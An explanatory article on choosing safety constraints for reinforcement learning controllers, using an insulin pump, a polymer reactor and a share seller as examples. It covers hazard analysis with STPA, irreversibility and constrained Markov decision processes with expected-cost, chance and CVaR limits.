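# Choosing safety constraints for reinforcement learning in medical, industrial and financial control

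## Reinforcement learning as a controller, and where safety can be added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers assign to results. It is best known for beating people at games such as Go and Dota 2, but it can also train a controller, a program that repeatedly measures a process and adjusts it to keep it where people want it. Researchers have trained such controllers to dose insulin, run chemical reactors and sell large blocks of shares, mostly in simulation.

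A wrong dose can put a patient in a coma, and a wrong coolant setting can wreck a reactor, so designers build safeguards into the training of reinforcement learning controllers or add them around the trained controller. The right safeguards, and how strict they should be, depend largely on how the process fails.

### The control loop

A household thermostat shows the basic control loop. A sensor measures the room temperature, the controller compares it with the set temperature, a heater acts on the difference, and the loop repeats. Many industrial controllers do this with a fixed formula. For example, a proportional-integral (PI) controller computes its correction from the present error and the sum of past errors, using weights that an engineer tunes.

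Reinforcement learning keeps the control loop but replaces the formula with a rule learned through training. At each step the controller receives the state, a description of the process at that moment, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward.

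Control engineers speak of a controller and a plant where machine-learning researchers speak of an agent and an environment (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Engineers also tend to minimise a "cost" rather than maximise a reward. In safety research, however, "cost" means a number, recorded at each step, that measures unsafe behaviour and stays separate from the reward, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026).

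The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state consists of sensor readings and a list of ingredients, the action is a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is the rate of production. The state and action can contain many numbers, but the reward is always a single number, so a designer who has only a reward must put production, wear and explosions on one scale.

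### Three running cases

Three controllers serve as running examples.

| | Insulin pump | Cooled reactor | Share seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | every five minutes | every half hour | every minute, say |
| State | glucose reading, carbohydrate eaten, insulin still active, time of day | concentrations, temperature, distance from targets, present settings | shares left, time left, prices and standing orders in the market |
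| Action | insulin dose | change in initiator feed and in coolant temperature | number of shares to offer now, and at what price |
| Reward | highest with glucose in the target range, worst for low glucose | progress towards the targets, plus a bonus for staying there | cash received, measured against the price at the start |
| Disastrous action | a large dose while earlier insulin is still working | warmer coolant for a tank that is already hot and full of initiator | selling the whole remainder at once into a thin market |

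The pump treats a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Its state is the one in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a program practised on simulated patients, choosing among six doses from zero to 320 times the patient's basal (background) dose. Rewards in this field peak inside a target range. In *GUIDE* (2026), the glucose reward for each hour is the sum of scores for twelve predicted values, five minutes apart. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) penalises low glucose more than high because low glucose is the more acute danger. The paper counts values below 70 mg/dL as low and below 54 as severely low. Its program recommends meals and extra doses but leaves the basal dose fixed, so its task is related to the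 pump's but not the same. The disaster here is delayed, because a second large dose on top of the first may look harmless for several more decisions before glucose falls sharply.

The reactor comes from *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), by Durkin, Stolte and colleagues at Imperial College London and Shell. It is a simulated one-cubic-metre tank in which a chemical called an initiator starts a reaction that turns a raw material into a polymer. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling jacket carries away. Heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat. The tank normally runs at 350 to 355 K, and at about 365 K the reaction runs away. The controller earns reward for bringing the temperature and polymer concentration closer to their targets, plus up to 10 points per step for holding both close to target. It receives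 −1,000 if the temperature overshoots its target by more than 50 degrees. That threshold is far above 365 K, so the penalty arrives well after the decision that caused it.

The share seller works for an institution whose holding is too large for the market to absorb at the current price. Buyers' standing orders queue at each price level, and a large sale uses up several levels in turn, which pushes the price down and can prompt other traders to react. Selling slowly avoids this but exposes the seller to price changes in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) describes the task as balancing market impact against this timing risk.

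### What the policy maximises

The standard mathematical model for all three cases is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds everything from the past that still matters for the future.

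Designers of the pump's controller have to work to make that true. A glucose reading alone does not show how much insulin has yet to act, so the state must include that amount too. *Active Query Selection* assumes that a dose loses a quarter of its original amount each hour. If one unit was injected an hour ago and two units three hours ago, 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 units are still active. The reactor fails the assumption even with similar additions to its state, because the controller has no measurement of the initiator or the reactive fragments it produces, and two tanks with the same readings can be at quite different distances from a runaway.

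The policy's objective is the expected value of the discounted total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance might do. The discount makes near rewards count for more than distant ones, and Murphy gives a handy reading of it: γ = 1 − 1/T suits a process that will last about T more steps.

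The discount factor γ affects safety because it sets how much weight later harm has in the current decision. Suppose a dose of insulin acts for four hours, which is 48 of the pump's five-minute steps. With γ = 0.99, a dangerous low at the end of that time carries 62% of its full weight in the decision to give the dose. With γ = 0.9, it carries less than 1% and has almost no effect on the policy. Durkin and colleagues train with γ = 0.9, but their steps last half an hour, so their effective horizon is about five hours.

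A learner has to try an action to find out what it is worth. Exploration means sometimes choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best. In *Active Query Selection*, the program can choose any dose but is more likely to choose doses with higher estimated value. At the start of training these estimates are unreliable, so it chooses the largest dose about as often as no dose. The program trained this way for 2,000 simulated episodes.

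### Learning on the live system, in a simulator or from records

In online learning on the live system, the policy improves from the results of its own actions, so every exploratory mistake affects the real process. This would be unacceptable in treating a patient. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls unrestricted trial and error infeasible, costly or dangerous for most real problems, and Durkin and colleagues rule out half-trained controllers on production plants on both safety and financial grounds. Live learning does have one advantage over the alternatives, which is that when the policy overrates an action, it tries the action and can correct its estimate from the result.

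An agent trained in a simulator makes its mistakes in software, but it can still fail in use where the simulator differs from the real world. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts these differences by whether they occur in the action, the observation, the next state or the reward. The action differs when a blocked tube delivers less insulin than commanded, and the observation differs when a sensor reads low. The next state is probably the hardest to simulate accurately, because it depends on how a particular body, tank or market responds. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe-learning algorithms on one set of simulated patients and tested them on others, where policies that had met their safety constraints in training frequently broke them. Such a difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift.

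The problem is cruder in financial markets. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), many training set-ups for selling programs model only an order's direct effect on the price, or leave out market impact altogether. In a simulator without market impact, selling everything at once costs nothing, so this disastrous action can look like a good one.

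Training also makes simulator errors matter more than their average size suggests, because it searches for high reward, and some of the highest rewards occur where the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this simulator exploitation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which researchers fitted simulators of a four-legged robot to 10,000 rows of recorded walking that contained no falls. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes under actual physics. The simulators had no data on falls, and the policies had moved far from the recorded states. A well-run plant's records have the same gap, because its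 operators work to avoid the events that a simulator would need to learn from.

Offline learning skips the simulator and trains the policy directly on records of past operation, with no experiments during training. Durkin and colleagues prefer it for chemical plants because accurate simulators are slow and expensive, and most processes will never have one. But many algorithms can overvalue actions missing from the records, because they estimate an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. They choose that best action from all possible actions, including ones no operator ever took. The estimates for those actions are guesses, some of them far too high, and taking the maximum selects the inflated ones. The error then spreads backwards to every state that leads there. A trial on a live system would expose the mistake, but the records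 contain no results for untried actions. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that a learner can therefore treat an unknown action as the best one and carry it out with confidence.

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to what the records contain. Behaviour cloning goes furthest, imitating past operators and ignoring the reward. Other methods allow improvement but consider only actions that appear in the data. Both approaches limit how much the policy can improve, because a policy that never departs from the records cannot do better than the people who made them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* treats the permitted distance from the records as the critical design decision. Durkin and colleagues generated unusually helpful records by running 100 differently tuned PI controllers per scenario, including some that were aggressive enough to risk a runaway and that a real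 plant would be unlikely to run deliberately.

### Why average reward tolerates rare disasters

Suppose the simulator is perfect and training works. The policy can still be dangerous, because its objective is an average.

Take the reactor's reward scale, 10 points for each half hour on target and −1,000 for a runaway, and leave out discounting and the smaller terms. The two start-up policies here are invented. A cautious one reaches the target with 40 hours of the run left and earns 80 × 10 = 800 points. A fast one gets there ten hours sooner and earns 1,000, but one run in 50 ends in a runaway and scores −1,000. The fast policy's average is

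0.98 × 1,000 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 960.

It scores much higher, and would continue to score higher until runaways reached one run in ten. The objective allows enough good runs to offset a wrecked reactor. The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has the same structure with lower stakes. It gains a point for each can it collects and loses 3 when its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. If the battery rarely dies, the best policy by that measure is to keep searching on a low charge.

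A larger penalty helps, but its size is hard to choose. To make the fast start-up the worse choice, the penalty has to exceed 9,000 if one run in 50 fails, and about two million if one run in 10,000 fails. The right figure depends on how much extra reward the risky policy earns and how often it fails, neither of which the designer knows before training. Rare failures may also never appear in training. At one failure in 10,000 runs, a training programme of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no runaway, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference.

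### Four places to add safety

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) notes that most learned and conventional insulin controllers optimise overall glucose levels but have no explicit mechanism to guard against high-risk doses. A designer can add such a mechanism in one or more of four places.

- The reward can carry a penalty for unsafe events, like the reactor's −1,000. This needs no new machinery, but the penalty has to compete with everything else the policy can earn.
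- Training can impose a constraint, which keeps a separate cost below a limit and turns the model into a constrained Markov decision process. The designer then states how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable instead of guessing its price, though a limit met in training may not hold for a new patient or market.
- A check at run time, such as a shield or safety filter, sits between the policy and the pump, valve or exchange and blocks or alters actions that look dangerous. It can protect against a policy that nobody has retrained, provided its own test for danger is sound.
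- A person can approve, veto or replace actions, or stop the controller. That takes time and attention: an operator might review a reactor setting every half hour, but no one is going to review a pump's 288 decisions a day.

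## How the consequences of failure differ

Choosing among the four places to add safety starts with considering what happens when the controller fails. Harm is damage, such as an injury, a wrecked tank or lost money. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm if circumstances are bad enough. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference between hazard and harm with a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is the hazard, and whether it harms anyone depends on which way the wind is blowing. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so they put the safeguards on the release.

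One controller can have several hazards. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) lists two for an artificial pancreas, which combines a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizure, unconsciousness and death. Too little can let glucose rise enough to cause tissue damage and, in extreme cases, death. These hazards call for opposite responses and leave very different amounts of time to act.

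### Seven features of a failure

Seven features bear on the choice of safeguard.

- Severity is how bad the harm can get.
- Reversibility is whether the person, plant or account can get back to its earlier condition, and at what cost.
- Time to harm is the time between a wrong action and damage that nobody can prevent any longer.
- A safe state is a condition in which people can leave the system without harm. It usually has a duration.
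- Frequency is how often the hazard arises in ordinary use.
- Observability is whether a sensor or a person can detect the hazard before the time to harm runs out.
- The harm also falls on someone, who may or may not be the person who chose the controller.

A failure's severity is different from its reversibility, though the two are easy to confuse. When the body has no insulin, it burns fat instead of sugar, and acids called ketones build up in the blood. This can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that kills more than 90% of untreated patients but under 2% of those who receive modern care, according to *Effect of Insulin Pump Use on Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Type 1 Diabetes*. The condition is severe but usually reversible with treatment. A sale at a slightly poor price can't be undone, but it hardly matters.

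The features depend more on the failure than on the controller, so the pump needs two columns, one for each failure. The entries for the reactor and the share seller are judgements based on how those processes work, and a real plant or trading desk would have to measure them.

| | Pump gives too much insulin | Pump gives too little insulin | Reactor runs away | Seller dumps all its shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
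| Severity | up to death | up to death | wrecked tank, possible injuries | financial loss, at most the value of the shares |
| Reversibility | good if someone gives sugar early | usually good in hospital | none | the sale stands, but later income can replace the money |
| Time to harm | perhaps an hour or more | several hours to most of a day | short once heat outruns cooling | seconds |
| Safe state | no insulin, plus sugar; lasts a few hours | none without insulin | initiator off, full cooling; lasts while the cooling does | no orders; lasts until the price moves |
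| Frequency | possible at every meal or correction | whenever delivery stops or falls short | mainly at start-up and changes of setting | at every large sale |
| Observable in time? | partly | glucose yes, ketones no | temperature yes, initiator no | standing orders yes, traders' reactions no |
| Who bears the harm | patient | patient | staff, neighbours, owner | institution and its clients |

An insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered or supply sugar. Stopping the pump after an overdose is therefore necessary but not sufficient for safety, because the insulin already under the skin keeps working. Glucose takes time to fall, so a patient who is awake has time to eat something, but a sleeping patient may miss the warning. The estimate of active insulin in the controller's state gives an earlier warning than the glucose sensor.

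Too little insulin causes harm more slowly than too much. Pumps use only rapid-acting insulin, so there is no long-acting reserve when delivery stops. *Effect of Insulin Pump Use* reports that ketones first appear after four to six hours. *Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking* cites clinical estimates by Klonoff and colleagues that ketones rise by about 0.20 mmol/L an hour after a pump stops and reach 3.0 mmol/L after about 14 hours. Severe ketone levels appear after 13 to 21 hours. Some patients have less time. Baird (2009), in *Relapse of diabetic ketoacidosis secondary to insulin pump malfunction*, describes a 14-year-old who had just recovered from ketoacidosis and restarted her pump. Within about six hours, a blood ketone test pointed to a relapse while another standard blood measure was still normal. A controller that receives only glucose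 readings would not have that warning.

The reactor's time to harm is the least certain entry because it depends on how much unmeasured initiator has built up in the tank. A runaway could begin and end between two of the controller's half-hourly decisions. The safe state, shutting off the initiator and cooling at full power, works well if it starts early enough. A runaway may also harm neighbours, who gain nothing from faster production and never agreed to the risk, so the plant's owner should probably not decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

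For the share seller, the most important entry is the time to harm. An order can fill in seconds, before any person can react, so a safeguard has to check it before it reaches the market. A slow rise in ketones leaves time for a person to respond to an alarm. The seller's loss is limited, however, because its shares cannot be worth less than nothing. A program that borrows money or sells shares it does not own can lose more money than it has.

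### Does a worse consequence call for a stricter constraint?

The usual answer is yes, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. The worse a harm is, the more it is worth giving up to make it less likely.
2. A stricter constraint makes the harm less likely.
3. A stricter constraint costs only reward, such as production, speed or profit.

It is more important to prevent a worse harm, particularly one that also ends everything the controller might have achieved afterwards. A stricter constraint makes that harm less likely only if it limits the right quantity and something detects violations in time, so whether it helps is an empirical question. Zhou and colleagues tested a monitor that overrode dangerous insulin commands in simulated patients, and it prevented 54% of the potential hazards. They also warn that a false alarm can lead to a needless correction that creates a new hazard, so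 their measure of average risk includes hazards that the monitor causes.

The premise that stricter constraints only reduce reward is the weakest, because restraint can also do harm. *A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a case in which human staff stopped a patient's insulin infusion after a glucose reading of 69 mg/dL, just under the usual threshold for low, though the patient had no symptoms. About three hours later the reading was 182, and the protocol called for restarting the infusion at half the earlier rate, but nobody did. The next reading, about seven and a half hours after that, was 471. By then the infusion had been off for 11 hours, and the patient developed ketoacidosis. Other factors contributed, as the report's title indicates. Still, a safety cost that counted only low glucose would have recorded one slight violation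 and then nothing while the patient deteriorated.

An unnecessary plant shutdown loses production and forces another start-up, when a runaway is most likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each restart has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a runaway. If one alarm in 100 is genuine, shutting down at every alarm removes ten times as much risk as the restarts add. If a stricter threshold causes so many false alarms that only one in 5,000 is genuine, each shutdown adds five times as much risk as it removes. A designer needs to know both rates to set the threshold well.

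Halting a sale leaves the seller holding the shares. Suppose an institution still has £10 million of shares to sell when a limit on market impact stops it for a day. If finishing the sale would have pushed the price down by 0.5%, the halt saves £50,000. But if the share price typically moves 2% in a day, the institution will also typically gain or lose £200,000 while it waits. That risk may be reasonable in a calm market, but buyers tend to withdraw when prices are falling, so the limit is likely to stop the sale when waiting is most dangerous.

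The argument holds if "stricter" means tolerating a lower chance of harm from any cause, including inaction, but not if it means that the controller does less. Doing less protects people only while the safe state lasts, so any rule that stops the controller needs another rule for when it resumes or who takes over.

Some theoretical work avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can choose not to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar, and proves that an algorithm that always explores on its first round can suffer unlimited expected losses. A program deciding whether to buy a share can abstain, but an insulin pump cannot, because giving no insulin is also a dosing decision.

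### When there is no way back

Many learning algorithms explore by favouring states the agent has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter if no policy can get it back into the air after a crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes ergodicity informally as the ability to recover eventually from any mistake. It points out that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break long before the agent had explored them.

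When mistakes can't be undone, learning from scratch can be hopeless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and its first choice is permanent, so it needs prior knowledge or help. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor in unfamiliar states. They prove that it can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

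Moldovan and Abbeel start from what the agent already believes about its environment. They require it to be able to return. Someone may recall the agent at any moment, and from wherever it then is, there must be a return policy that brings it back to its starting state s₀ with at least a chosen probability δ:

P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. A policy that meets the requirement is called δ-safe. With δ = 0.98, the agent may take a route only if it has at least a 98% chance of getting home after a recall.

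Safety depends on the whole policy, so forbidding a list of dangerous states is not enough. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and action. An action with a small chance of disaster may be acceptable once, but repeating it for ever is nearly certain to end badly. The agent also needs to know which path leads back, because if it knows only that one of two paths does, it could take the wrong one.

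Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard, so the computation can become unmanageable as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace it with a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their method first finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that keeps the return likely enough. The stricter condition makes the method somewhat more cautious than necessary, and in one small example its estimate of the chance of failure was twice the true figure.

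The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The test measured how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
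| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, but among the constrained rovers, the more cautious ones learned less. A simpler version of the constraint, which treated the rover's average beliefs about the terrain as certain, did as badly as no constraint.

A step can be unsafe even if it is possible to return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared exploration methods on a smaller patch of Mars. One method avoided unsafe ground but ignored the way back, and it quickly reached a place with no safe path onwards. Another considered only whether it could reach and leave each place, and it could go anywhere according to its model. The method that combined both requirements explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely.

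The return requirement suits the pump and reactor fairly well. For the pump, "home" could be glucose in the target range with little active insulin. Since the pump can lower glucose but not raise it, a dose passes the test only if glucose would level off safely with no further insulin. For the reactor, the test is whether full cooling can still bring the temperature down, and the controller can only estimate this. The requirement does not suit the share seller, because its task is to reach a state it will not return from.

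A related sense of ergodicity is more useful in finance. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic when the average over many separate runs equals the long-run average within a single run. In their example, an investor starts with 100 units of wealth and, on each coin toss, gains 50% for heads or loses 40% for tails. The average over many investors grows by 5% a round, but after two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so only one investor in four is ahead. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical investor loses about 5% a round and, over many rounds, ends up with almost nothing. When researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on a version where it chose how much to stake, it also lost money over time.

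Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns about 89 points a trip through a crowd and 80 by a longer route. Each trip through the crowd has a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A longer planning horizon is enough to favour the longer route, which has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. It does not fix the coin toss, because staking everything maximises expected wealth over any number of rounds. That problem matters for a trading program that reinvests its gains, and much less for a single sale.

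### From an accident to a constraint

Training a policy requires a more specific rule than "do not harm the patient". The *STPA Handbook* describes a four-step method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), for deriving usable rules from the accidents to be prevented. STPA treats safety as a control problem and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situations, including when every component works as designed.

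In STPA, the analyst lists the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then rewrites each hazard as a constraint. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a reinforcement learning insulin controller under development in Canada. The losses they list include life, quality of life and money, and their two hazards are a dose larger or smaller than the patient needs. The resulting constraints forbid both overdosing and underdosing, but the word "needs" is too vague for a machine to check. The STPA handbook warns against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard for the same reason.

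The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. In Rismani and colleagues' diagram, the learned controller sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and a monitor reports glucose. The patient has no direct feedback channel to the controller or the pump, so someone who feels shaky cannot report it to the controller.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks when it would be hazardous. The handbook gives four ways, which for the pump could look like this:

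- The controller gives no insulin while glucose is high and rising.
- It gives a dose while glucose is low and falling.
- It gives the right dose for a meal an hour too late.
- It pauses insulin for a good reason and keeps the pause going too long, as happened in the intensive care case.

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions for the pump.

Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, the possible causes of each unsafe action. Rismani and colleagues list seven causes, including a badly designed reward, a faulty glucose monitor, damaged tubing and a monitor that samples at the wrong rate. Only some of these are faults in the policy, so better training cannot remove them all.

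Each unsafe action then becomes a rule. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) words these rules as commands that a controller "shall provide" in one situation and "shall not provide" in another. Zhou and colleagues write such rules for insulin in a logic that a monitor can check at every step. One rule requires the controller to stop insulin when glucose is below a threshold, and another forbids it to stop insulin when glucose is above target and little insulin is active. A simple cap on doses could not replace these two rules, because whether the controller must stop insulin or must not depends on the situation. A training slide from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, has an equivalent rule for a chemical plant, where the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open.

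Learned controllers make the search for causes harder. An analyst can read an ordinary control program to see why it might issue a bad command, but cannot do the same with a neural network. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, use experiments instead. They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps and divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing to test each part separately. They add sensor noise, delayed responses and winds of up to 40 mph, and look for the conditions that precede failures. They then use the findings to change the reward or make the training conditions harder. They say the method can reveal failures that ordinary evaluation might miss, but it cannot guarantee that an arbitrary neural network is safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) had earlier used STPA to find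 safety requirements for a neural network controller with a run-time safeguard.

STPA is based on the worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. It can therefore show what to constrain, but setting the limit takes a separate judgement about how much harm is tolerable. For example, the handbook's braking constraint requires an aircraft to slow down within "TBD seconds" of landing.

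## What a safety constraint can require

STPA can show that an insulin controller must not let glucose fall too low. To train a policy, the designer has to turn that requirement into a numerical condition, such as "no more than ten minutes of low glucose a night". This could mean ten minutes on average, on all but a few nights, or on every night, and a policy that satisfies one of these conditions can badly fail another.

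### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more costs added, each with its own limit. At every step the controller receives a reward, as before, and also a cost c. For the pump, c could be 5 when glucose spends the five-minute step below 70 mg/dL and 0 when it does not. Adding up the costs over a run, here one night, gives the total

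Z = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

which is the number of minutes of low glucose that night. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

Kushwaha and colleagues allow any number of costs, and the pump needs at least two, one for low glucose and one for high. Each cost also has to measure the right thing. The low-glucose cost above counts a minute at 69 mg/dL the same as a minute at 40, so no form of constraint on that cost can treat the minute at 40 as worse.

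*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms of safety constraint and proves how they are related. The forms differ in whether they apply to the total over a run or to each step, and in whether they concern an average or every run. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) covers constraints on the worst share of runs.

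### Three policies for one night

Take three invented insulin policies:

- A causes 10 minutes of low glucose every night.
- B causes 200 minutes on 5% of nights and none on the rest.
- C causes 400 minutes on 1% of nights and none on the rest.

*High number of hypoglycaemic episodes identified by CGM among home-dwelling older people*, a Norwegian study, recorded low-glucose episodes lasting from 15 minutes to more than eight hours. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes a 2010 monitoring study that found lows on 8.5% of nights, with a mean duration of 81 minutes. Patients and the people around them failed to notice almost half of these events. Averaged over all nights, the lows lasted about seven minutes a night, so those patients as a group would have met a mean limit of 10 minutes.

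| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 10 minutes | pass (10) | pass (10) | pass (4) |
| At most 1% of nights over 60 minutes | pass (0%) | fail (5%) | pass (1%) |
| Worst 5% of nights average at most 60 minutes | pass (10) | fail (200) | fail (80) |
| No night over 60 minutes | pass | fail | fail |
| At most 1% of nights with any low glucose | fail (100%) | fail (5%) | pass (1%) |
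| No low glucose at any step | fail | fail | fail |

No policy is best on every row. Policy A passes every constraint that tolerates a few minutes of low glucose but fails every constraint on whether low glucose happens at all. Policy C has the lowest mean, but also the nights with the most time in low glucose.

### A limit on the average

An expected-cost constraint has the form

E[Z] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs. This is the most common form, largely because the cost then has the same structure as the reward, and training methods can handle both with the same tools. According to Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, the expected cost depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a small problem with known probabilities, finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, a standard kind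 of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

That convenience is also a weakness. A mean limit depends only on how often the patient is low overall, so it treats A, whose low minutes come ten at a time, the same as B, whose low minutes come 200 at a time. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit allows violations in every run if they are small enough, as they are under A. This may be tolerable for ten minutes of mildly low glucose, but their example is a self-driving car, where one collision is too many.

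Optimisation can itself produce a policy that meets an average limit by concentrating the harm in a few nights. The best policy in a constrained Markov decision process sometimes has to choose actions at random, because a mixture of two policies can reach the limit exactly. Suppose the limit is a mean of 10 minutes of low glucose per night. A cautious policy causes none, while an aggressive one causes 200 minutes every night but scores better on everything else. Using the aggressive policy on a random 5% of nights gives a mean of exactly 10 minutes, which satisfies the constraint, but no doctor would allow it.

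The average also covers different starting conditions. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy the limit overall while individual runs break it. If the starting conditions include different patients, B's figures could come from one patient in 20 who is low for 200 minutes every night while the other 19 are never low. If it matters which patients are harmed, the designer needs a separate limit for each patient, or at least for each group of similar patients.

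### A limit on the probability

A chance constraint bounds how often something bad happens:

P(Z > 60) ≤ 0.01.

In words, at most one night in 100 may have more than 60 minutes of low glucose. Wachi and colleagues give a version called a joint chance constraint, which bounds the probability that the process enters an unsafe state at any step of the run:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ δ.

"Joint" means that the bound covers all the steps together. Limiting each step separately to a 1% chance is far weaker. An eight-hour night has 96 five-minute steps, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a low, 62% of nights would contain at least one.

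The joint form suits failures that either happen or don't. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give the example of a chemical plant that may explode above some temperature or pressure. They limit the probability of an explosion directly, because a penalty in the reward would leave that probability unknown. They applied their method to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller kept the outflow steady, subject to a limit on the probability that the tank's level or concentrations would go out of range.

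A chance constraint does not account for how far a run goes past the threshold. C passes the 60-minute version with 400-minute nights and would also pass it with 480-minute nights. Once a night's total low-glucose time reaches 61 minutes, the night counts as a violation, and further low glucose that night does not make the constraint harder to meet. Unless some other cost or reward counts the extra minutes, training does not discourage them.

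Chance constraints are also harder to optimise, because the calculation must track which run each unsafe step belongs to. Lu and Yi do this by adding to the state a budget that starts at the limit and falls with each unsafe step. Their method calculates the probability of exhausting the budget from every combination of state, remaining budget and time. For small problems, they prove that the number of samples needed to learn a good policy safely depends on problem size in much the same way as without a chance constraint. Certifying policies whose risk is close to the permitted probability takes extra samples. The proof assumes a solver that can find the best certified policy, but Lu and Yi do not show that such a solver would be fast.

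### A limit on the worst share of runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst given share of runs. A CVaR constraint on the worst 5% of nights has the form

CVaR₀.₉₅(Z) ≤ d.

Value at risk is the smallest cost that a chosen share of runs does not exceed. Chow and colleagues treat a limit on value at risk as another name for a chance constraint. Value at risk does not measure how large the costs are in the remaining runs. Under Policy C, 99% of nights have no low glucose, so its value at risk at the 99% level is zero, whatever happens on the other 1%.

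Chow and colleagues define CVaR by a formula that training methods can work with:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) }.

Here (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or zero otherwise. For C with α = 0.95, the minimum is at ν = 0. The average excess is then 1% of 400, or 4 minutes, and dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of 80 minutes. Averaging C's worst 5% of nights gives the same answer, because one fifth of them have 400 minutes and the rest have none. B's worst 5% of nights all have 200 minutes, so its CVaR is 200 minutes.

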